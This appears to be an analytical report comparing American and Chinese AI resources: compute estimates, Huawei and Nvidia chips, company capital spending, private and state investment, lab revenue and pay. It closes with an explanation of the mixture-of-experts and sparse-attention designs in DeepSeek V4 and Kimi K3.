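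Training models is harder than running them because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. In early December iXBT reported that DeepSeek still used Nvidia chips to train large models. DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next generation, V5, on the Ascend 950, according to iXBT's *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026).

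DeepSeek may soon have enough Huawei chips to repeat its V4-Pro training run. Bloomberg reported in September that DeepSeek intended to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Together they would have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, roughly the same as ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia. DePue estimated that the V4-Pro run took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells. Repeating it would take about 10,000 to 12,500 950DTs if they achieved the same share of their rated speed. The main obstacles would be software and reliability.

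Some models have been trained on Chinese chips. Huawei says it trained its 135-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra on its own Ascend chips, and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 may be another example. None of the leading Chinese models in the earlier comparisons is known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips.

Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. But there were still signs that it used Nvidia's Hopper chips for its language models. If a lack of advanced chips did delay its releases in November, Chinese chips were not yet an adequate replacement.

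## How much compute each side has

At the end of 2025 American companies owned well over ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies. Adding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad to the Chinese side lowers the ratio to about five to one. Both ratios compare computing power in H100-equivalents, which don't account for memory, and the second depends on some large guesses.

### Counts by owner and by territory

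Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips it designed itself. The world total was therefore about 20 million, of which Chinese companies owned slightly more than 1 million and the five American companies about 14 million.

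Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips designers sold, mainly from the revenue they report, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Chips sold to China are easier to assign than most, because Nvidia and AMD designed some chips specifically to comply with the export rules, and nearly all of those went to China. A chip can enter the count months before anyone uses it, because designers record the revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers.

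The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and chips from the smaller Chinese designers. It also assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, which lowers the Chinese total because Chinese labs rent from foreign companies. The effect on the American total is small, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent mainly from other American companies.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a second count, based on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, which makes their destinations easier to trace. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China made itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* puts the American share at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

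*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China received 18% of the chips by number. China has only 10% of the compute, so its average AI chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

A count by territory assigns each chip to the country where it is located, regardless of who uses it. A Blackwell chip in Malaysia counts as Malaysian whether ByteDance or Microsoft uses it. A smuggled chip may also still be counted in the country it passed through.

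A third approach is to list known clusters, or groups of chips that work together. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* added up the 482 clusters in an Epoch AI dataset that have a confirmed location and speed. Federal Reserve staff treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque (Federal Reserve, 2026).

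| Basis of the count | Period | United States | China | Chinese compute left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | smuggled, rented abroad, smaller Chinese designers |
| Territory | 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | about 10% | rented abroad, perhaps some smuggled |
| Known clusters | 2010 to 2025 | 77.6% | 10.8% | undisclosed clusters, rented abroad |

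### What Chinese companies can use

None of these counts includes everything Chinese companies have access to. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to fill the gap by adding up four sources of supply:

| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
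| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About 200,000 of the Chinese-made total comes from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other designers that Epoch AI's ownership count omits.

The largest of the four figures is also the least certain. ChinaTalk started with known data centres abroad, such as one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent, but that includes capacity rented to customers of any nationality, so it is too loose an upper limit to narrow ChinaTalk's estimate.

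ChinaTalk also published an estimate based on demand, which came to 2.8 million H100-equivalents too. It estimated that serving all of China's AI users would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. At 55% utilisation, that requires 431,000, and training adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, so it divided by 0.2 to get 2.8 million.

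The agreement between the two estimates is weaker than it looks. Using 10% instead of 20% in the last step would give 5.6 million, and using 30% would give 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. On ChinaTalk's figures, only about 271,000 are busy on average. Dividing that by 0.2 gives 1.4 million, half the published result.

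Another check is a Chinese government speech, cited in a reader's comment under the first article, that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit. The 16-bit figure is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's first three rows give for chips inside China.

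A Chinese total of 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 fits most of this evidence. That is between a seventh and a fifth of what the five American companies owned, although Chinese companies rent some of those American-owned chips.

These totals are already out of date. The compute in AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world's total stock at the end of 2025, and Huawei about 0.9 million. Unless smuggling or renting grew enormously, the ratio of US to Chinese compute rose during 2026.

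### Single labs and data centres

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American labs used in December 2025, whoever owned the chips:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta's AI lab | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
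| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The figure for OpenAI is the best supported, because OpenAI is the only one of the five companies that has disclosed its capacity over time, measured in electrical power. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew more, 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

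There are no comparable estimates for Chinese labs. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites one estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. That fits Epoch AI's figures, which imply about 2 million H100-equivalents inside China, including smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total is higher, which would give OpenAI about 60% as much compute as China. China's compute is also divided among many competing labs and used for shopping recommendations and video surveillance.

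The largest known Chinese clusters are far smaller than an American lab's supply. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster and the one DeepSeek reportedly plans each come to about 80,000 H100-equivalents, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI used. Both companies also have chips outside these clusters, so the figures understate their total compute.

Researchers can use satellite images to measure data centres whose owners disclose little. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. The four buildings with dense cooling could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Three showed signs of operating, such as moving fans and water vapour above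 a cooling tower.

The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. They estimate that the site has about 113,000 Ascends, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined in depth seem likely to match or slightly exceed that. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as the Huawei site.

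### Single training runs

Epoch AI also estimates the compute used to train individual models and labels each estimate "confident", "likely" or "speculative". The last column below compares each model's training compute with that of Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's best model of late 2025.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Relative to Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
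| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | confident | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 1 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely | 8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 16 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | likely | 83 |
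| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 119 |

The ratio of American to Chinese compute depends greatly on which models one compares. GPT-5 used about 4 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, and Grok 4 used almost 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Among the better-supported estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 10 times as much as DeepSeek-V3, which came out two months earlier, and Grok 3 used about 100 times as much. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, uses a figure of roughly 16 times for the American advantage. That is a sensible middle figure for 2025, but 5 or 50 times would also be defensible.

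More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Training Grok 3 took about 90 times as much compute as training DeepSeek-R1, but Grok 3 scored no higher on the ECI.

Epoch AI's table ends in December 2025, before DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. DePue estimates how many Blackwell chips those models needed and for how long. The midpoints of his ranges, at a B200's 16-bit speed, give roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Kimi K3 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ for V4-Pro. Using the 8-bit speed would double both figures.

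If that is right, the compute Moonshot used in its training runs grew at least threefold in about eight months, but Kimi K3 still took less than GPT-4 or at most slightly more. Kimi K3's American competitors were probably trained on far more, but nobody can calculate the ratio for 2026 without estimates for those models.

### Why the final run understates the difference

The final training run for a model uses a small part of a leading lab's compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

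By a rough calculation, the final training run can take a small share of a company's compute. OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025, averaging about 900,000 if it grew at a constant percentage rate. If half of that went to research and ran at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, it could perform about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. GPT-5's final training run used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1% of that. Even if the research chips were used only a quarter as efficiently, the share would be about 5%.

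A Chinese lab may have enough compute for a final training run of competitive size and still fall behind, because it can test fewer ideas beforehand and do less reinforcement learning afterwards. ChinaTalk estimates that training and research across all of China require about 128,000 H100-equivalents. Half of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 was nearly seven times that. The Chinese estimate rests largely on assumptions, including how many training runs each lab does in a year, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for the whole country's training compute to match that of one American lab.

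Serving customers takes chips away from research, and Chinese labs are short of chips for both. Understanding AI, whose writer met researchers at Moonshot and visited several other Chinese labs, concluded that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI. Qian says the shortage also leaves Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder to recruit people from American labs. Chinese companies have a motive to emphasise the shortage, since it makes their results look more impressive, but Moonshot gave up revenue when it stopped accepting subscribers in July.

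### Can electricity make up for fewer chips?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in the spring of 2026 that China could build frontier AI by using four or ten times as many chips, since AI calculations run in parallel. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* also quotes him as saying that China makes 60% or more of the world's mainstream chips. Most of those are not AI chips, but China does have the cheap electricity that the extra chips would need.

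Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) describes the building boom around Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with 89 data centres operating or planned. Electricity there costs about 0.36 yuan (5 cents) per kilowatt-hour, less than half the industrial price in Beijing. New sites in the area typically take 12 to 18 months to build, against 18 to 24 in the United States. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, though Qian notes that industry uses almost two-thirds of it.

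China uses less of its electricity for computing than the United States does. SemiAnalysis puts China's working data-centre capacity at 24 gigawatts, with about another 50 under construction or announced, compared with 56 gigawatts working in the United States. China therefore has 43% as much data-centre capacity as the United States, but only about 14% as much AI compute, by Epoch AI's count of compute located in each country. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because many data centres in both countries run ordinary computing. Still, the difference suggests that China isn't short of power, since a country that was would have chips waiting for electricity.

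All the Ascend chips that Huawei was expected to make in 2026 would need about 2.3 gigawatts before cooling, a tenth of the data-centre capacity China already has. This assumes about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, the rate for a cabinet of Ascend 950DTs.

Matching Nvidia's output for 2026 would take about 46 million Ascend 950s drawing more than 70 gigawatts. China might be able to supply that much power within a few years, given how much generating capacity it is already building. But Huawei would have to make 30 times as many chips as it does now.

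Cheap power doesn't save enough money to change this. The electricity to run one 950DT for a year costs about $700 at Ulanqab's price and $1,600 at Beijing's, while Epoch AI assumes the chip itself costs about $20,000.

Electricity would give China a real advantage if power shortages kept American companies from switching on chips they had already bought, or if Chinese chip production rose sharply. Limited memory supply makes a sharp rise in production unlikely before 2029. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to go from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times.

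## How much money and how many people each side has

The largest American technology companies spend about ten times as much as Alibaba and Tencent on data centres, chips and other lasting assets (capital expenditure, or capex). Private AI companies in the United States raised about 23 times as much as those in China in 2025. The leading American labs also earn far more from their models than Chinese labs do. These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. For example, Anthropic uses its revenue and investors' money to rent chips that Google and Amazon bought with their capex.

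### Capital expenditure

In October, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to company forecasts added up in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their January forecasts came to about $640 billion. The October total reflects a $5 billion cut to Microsoft's July forecast, which the company made because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

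The table shows capex in the third quarter of 2026 and free cash flow, the cash a company has left after paying for its operations and investments. The American figures are from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The Chinese figures are converted at 6.70 yuan to the dollar, the rate Alibaba uses in its accounts.

| Company | Capex | Free cash flow |
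|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Tencent | $12.1 billion | −$10.3 billion |
| Alibaba | $7.5 billion | −$5.1 billion |

Five of the six companies spent more cash than they took in, so they must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep spending at this rate. The American companies can raise far more. The four of them and Oracle together issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alibaba launched a $10 billion share sale in August to pay for AI infrastructure.

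Tencent's capex was more than six times its level a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). The earlier figure was unusually low. Tencent said at the time that a chip shortage was holding back its cloud business, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. The increase probably reflects better access to hardware as well as a larger budget. The 10,000 H200s that Tencent received in August can account for only a little of the spending, since they would have cost about $250 million at $25,000 each.

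Alibaba's capital expenditure was 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter ending 30 September 2026, up 60% from a year earlier but down from 67.8 billion in the previous quarter. The company attributes the annual increase partly to higher chip component prices and the timing of its purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Its computing capacity may therefore have grown more slowly than its spending. Alibaba had earlier promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan over three years. That minimum, about $57 billion, is less than Amazon spent in the third quarter alone.

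ByteDance is privately owned and doesn't publish quarterly accounts. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that the company had raised its budget for the year and was giving a larger share to Chinese chips. *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* (City News Service), citing local media, reported that co-founder Zhang Yiming told staff in November that the company would invest up to $70 billion over three years to catch up with the American labs, but that he did not expect it to do so until 2029 or 2030. The investment averages up to about $23 billion a year, roughly a tenth of Amazon's 2026 budget. Baidu, China's main search company, also builds data centres but is much smaller than the other three.

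### What a dollar buys

In the third quarter, the four American companies spent $207 billion, while Alibaba and Tencent together spent $19.7 billion, a ratio of 10.5 to 1. The ratio for the second and third quarters combined is about 10 to 1, so one unusual quarter does not explain the gap.

Capex leaves out some of Tencent's spending on AI. In the same quarter, Tencent also made large advance payments for computing power, which it counted in operating cash flow instead of capex. These payments lowered its free cash flow from plus 16.9 billion yuan to minus 69.1 billion, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). The difference of 86 billion yuan ($12.8 billion) is more than Tencent's capex that quarter. Including it lowers the ratio to 6.4, which is probably too low because American companies also have computing costs outside capex.

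Differences in price push the ratio back up. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300, 8-bit computing power costs about 2.3 times as much from Huawei. Land and construction are cheaper in China. Suppose that chips and servers make up 60% of an American company's capex, and that everything else costs 30% less in China. The Chinese cost of what one dollar buys in the United States would be:

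0.6 × 2.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = $1.66

| Basis of the comparison | American dollars per Chinese dollar |
|---|---|
| Reported capex | 10.5 |
| With Tencent's advance payments | 6.4 |
| With the payments, if all the money buys Chinese chips | 10.6 |

The last row is an upper estimate, since Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad, at prices closer to American ones. The 60% and 30% are only illustrative. The calculation leaves out cheap electricity because companies pay for it as they use it, and it costs little compared with the chips. The Next Web (2026) contrasts China's ample spare generating capacity with an underfunded American grid. That capacity may matter more for avoiding waits for a grid connection than for saving money.

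Adjusting for prices can't account for chips that a company isn't allowed to buy. Alibaba received approval for less than a tenth of the American chips it requested. On 19 November, three days after the remote access rule came out, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and its total investment. He blamed changes in computing policy around the world, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026).

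That is good evidence that chips limit Alibaba more than money does, although Wu had another reason to promise restraint. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that Alibaba's shares had fallen by about 40% during the year, partly because investors worried about its spending. Wu still expects investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, as Alibaba's own chip unit, T-Head, increases its supply. Bank of America expects the largest American data-centre companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, so the gap in capital spending will probably widen.

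### Private and state investment

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that private investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in American AI companies and $12.4 billion in Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. The data firm Quid counted financing such as venture capital for companies that had raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The growth rates in the report imply that the ratio was about 12 to 1 in 2024. In total since 2013, American companies have raised less than six times as much as Chinese ones.

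Much of the recent American money went to a few companies. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 and Anthropic raised $13 billion in September, together almost a fifth of the American total if Quid counted both rounds in full. Without those two rounds, the ratio of American to Chinese investment would be about 19. For generative AI, which produces text, images or code, the report's ratio is about 110.

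That last figure is a poor guide to the resources of Chinese labs. *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (Our World in Data, 2026) explains that the count excludes publicly listed companies and what companies spend internally on research and infrastructure. It therefore misses most of what Alibaba and Tencent spend on their own models and whatever ByteDance pays from its profits, as well as the internal spending of Google and Meta. But American companies have a proportionally smaller lead in capex than in private investment, so including capex would lower the overall ratio of American to Chinese spending.

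Quid's data also leave out Chinese government guidance funds, which invest state money to make a profit and promote official priorities. Researchers estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of $7.7 billion a year. Adding that to China's 2025 total lowers the ratio of American to Chinese investment from 23 to about 14. If the funds had invested all $184 billion in the last ten of those years, the ratio would be about 9. Including American public spending hardly changes the result, because AI-related federal contracts and grants totaled only $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

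Neither corrected ratio measures state funding for the labs that build frontier models. The estimate covers AI companies of every kind, and the funds invested most of the money before ChatGPT created a market for such models. In March 2025 China announced a new $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

### The labs' own revenue and capital

Most labs don't publish regular accounts, so estimates of their revenue depend on occasional statements and press reports. The table gives annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year. The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Z.ai are from the AI Index, and Alibaba's is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

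| Company | Annualised revenue | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $25 billion | by early 2026 |
| Anthropic | $19 billion | by early 2026 |
| Alibaba's AI lab and apps | $2.6 billion | third quarter of 2026 |
| Moonshot | over $1 billion | August 2026 |
| xAI | $428 million | by early 2026 |
| Z.ai | $53 million | by early 2026 |

OpenAI earned about 25 times as much as Moonshot. The dates used in this comparison favour Moonshot, whose revenue more than tripled between June and August. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, so the company has to earn most of its money from developers who pay to use its models.

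The American labs can also raise more from investors. Funding rounds valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025. By October 2026 both were seeking valuations of around $1 trillion in planned stock-market listings, The Business Times reports. Z.ai and MiniMax had already listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. That September, Z.ai began raising $5 billion from shares and convertible bonds (loans the lender can exchange for shares), according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). That is almost 100 times the annual revenue in the table, so investors are willing to fund a Chinese lab long before it makes a profit.

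ByteDance has far more money than the Chinese start-ups. It made a net profit of $20 billion on revenue of $120 billion in the first half of 2026, and banks agreed to lend it $29.6 billion in September, according to Huang in *TikTok parent’s revenue grows as AI spending pressures profits*. Its revenue comes mainly from advertising and online shopping. Its net profit margin has fallen from 26% in 2023 to about 17%, partly because of AI spending, but it could still afford to spend much more on AI if it could get the chips.

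### Why revenue matters to the gap

A lab that earns more can pay for more chips, which it can use to train a better model and serve more customers. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, almost three times as much as in 2024. That was more than all private investment in Chinese AI companies that year. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion.

Moonshot's revenue is small by comparison but large relative to the cost of a single training run. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for V3, $1 billion would rent about 57,000 H800s for a year. That many chips could repeat Kimi K3's final training run in about a week, if DePue's estimates of its size and efficiency are right. But Moonshot would need most of the rented chips to serve the customers who bring in the revenue, and it also has to pay for experiments and salaries. Higher revenue would therefore mainly let it run more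 experiments and serve more customers, if it could find the chips.

An AI company with little revenue can still get a lot of computing power if its owner is wealthy. xAI's annualised revenue was less than half of Moonshot's, yet it had an estimated 615,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025. Its parent, SpaceX, went public in June 2026 and plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. ByteDance is the closest Chinese equivalent, but Zhang's $70 billion over three years is less than SpaceX plans to spend in 2026.

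Chinese labs also earn less for similar work. Going by the costs in the British cyber tests, Z.ai would have to sell about two and a half times as many tasks as Anthropic to earn as much. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence blames a price war in a market with more than 1,100 large language models. He thinks the Chinese AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. He says ByteDance's Doubao is the most successful Chinese AI app at making money, while Tencent's and DeepSeek's chatbots are free.

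Alibaba's AI lab and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, spending about 3.40 yuan for every yuan they earned. Alibaba said the loss grew partly because of the cost of running its Qwen app. Its cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies and to Alibaba's own lab, made a profit of 8.8 billion yuan by the same measure, 1.7 billion less than the loss.

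A lab that charges low prices may still make money on each answer it sells. An Ascend 950DT that earns $17 an hour, as in DeepSeek's published data, would earn back its assumed price of $20,000 in seven weeks of constant use, not counting the cost of electricity and other equipment. Free users, idle chips and research could account for much of the industry's losses. If so, a lab with many paying customers could become profitable without raising its prices much.

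Lea says that lasting profits will require weaker competition and an industry shake-out. A shake-out would reduce the variety of labs that Gul considers a Chinese strength, but it might shorten China's lag behind the US, because the surviving labs could spread research costs over more customers and each would have a larger share of the country's scarce chips.

### Staff and pay

According to Qian, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. If that pay ratio holds for these two companies, DeepSeek's wage bill was about 1/160 of Anthropic's. The headcounts exaggerate the difference in research staff, because Anthropic also employs many people in sales and other business roles. DeepSeek's results suggest that a small team can stay within months of the frontier, at least while larger labs are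 showing which methods work.

Low pay lets a Chinese lab hire more engineers for the same money, but makes it harder to attract people who could work in California. To compete for them, ByteDance plans to offer staff in its AI division 300 million special shares that follow the value of its AI business, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation*. Qian thinks the chance to work at the frontier also draws researchers to American labs, in addition to the better pay and larger supply of chips.

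A few prominent researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, but most of their peers have stayed in the United States. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research that Qian cites, a loss of a little over 2% a year. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so a large-scale return would hurt American labs as well as help Chinese ones.

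The study followed people who had already chosen to work in America, so it doesn't measure how many talented graduates now stay in China from the start. DeepSeek has recruited many such graduates. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States from all countries has fallen by 89% since 2017. This decline will affect the size of the American workforce only gradually, because most of the researchers who came earlier are still there. It therefore explains little of China's present lag, but if it continues, Chinese labs may find it easier to hire good researchers in the 2030s.

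## How Chinese labs do more with less compute

A lab with few chips can stay close to a better-equipped rival by designing models that need less computation, by repeating what the rival has already shown to work, or by training on the outputs of the rival's models. Chinese labs describe their engineering in detail, but how much they rely on the outputs of American models is disputed.

### Models that use only part of themselves

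A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. In a dense model, every token passes through all the feed-forward weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides those weights among many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains how this works in 92 of K3's 93 layers:

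1. A small component called the router scores 896 experts for the token.
2. The 16 experts with the highest scores process the token, along with two shared experts that process every token.
3. The layer combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion of them, less than 4%, for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, with six of 384 experts active in each layer, plus a shared one, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

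Training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP, at six operations per token for each parameter in use. A dense model of the same size would have needed 33 times as much, close to the estimate for xAI's Grok 3. The true saving is much smaller, because a dense model of that size would also be more capable. Moonshot's experiments for the earlier Kimi K2 still show a real saving, since adding experts while holding compute constant consistently reduced the model's errors in predicting new text (*Read on Kimi-K2*, 2025).

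The design saves arithmetic but not memory, because every expert has to stay loaded in case the router chooses it. At 4 bits per parameter, K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. They would fill almost ten of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, which have an announced 144 gigabytes of memory each, before storing any user's conversation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on at least 64 linked chips. Needing this much memory is a drawback in China, where memory is probably the industry's tightest bottleneck.

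The experts are spread over many chips, so tokens have to move from chip to chip. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, and its chips process one group while the data for the next is in transit. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. DeepSeek also found that the arithmetic in these layers takes longer than the data transfers, so moderately slow links don't necessarily slow the model down. This helps explain why the H800 was so useful despite its slower links.

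### Attention that skips most of the text

Attention takes a lot of computation and memory when texts are long. A model normally compares each new token with every earlier one, and it keeps data about all of them in a cache. Doubling a text's length doubles the cache and roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons. Long texts are common now that models reason at length and work through large collections of files.

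DeepSeek-V4 uses sparse attention, which ignores most of the earlier text. In about half of V4-Pro's layers, it works as follows:

1. The model merges the cached data for every four tokens into one entry, so a text of a million tokens leaves 250,000 entries.
2. A component called the indexer gives each entry a quick relevance score, using cheap 4-bit arithmetic.
3. The model applies full attention only to the 1,024 entries with the highest scores and to the latest 128 tokens, which it keeps unmerged.

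The layers in between merge 128 tokens at a time and attend to all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. They give the model a coarse view of the whole text, while the sparse layers attend to a few places in finer detail.

With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache as DeepSeek-V3.2, which already used an earlier form of sparse attention. The advantage shrinks as texts get shorter, and for a brief question V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2 because it uses about a third more parameters per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer design that lets most of the prompt skip part of the network. The model's main network has 552 billion parameters, of which it uses 8 billion per token to read a prompt and 16 billion per token to write the answer.

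For K3, Moonshot instead replaced the growing cache with fixed-size tables in 69 of the 93 layers. The model updates the tables with each token, and old information fades. The tables can't reproduce an exact detail from far back, so the other 24 layers keep full attention. A text of a million tokens needs about 28 gigabytes of cache instead of 107. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the tables take up more memory than they save.

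Moonshot says K3's architecture, training methods and data together make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. Outsiders can't check that figure or tell how much of the gain comes from the architecture.

These methods let a Chinese lab train and serve a very large model with few chips. They are a weaker explanation for the short lag, because American labs can use them too. Google researchers helped develop mixture-of-experts models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use the design, and anyone can read DeepSeek's reports. Chinese engineering narrows the gap only if it improves faster than American engineering, most of which is secret.

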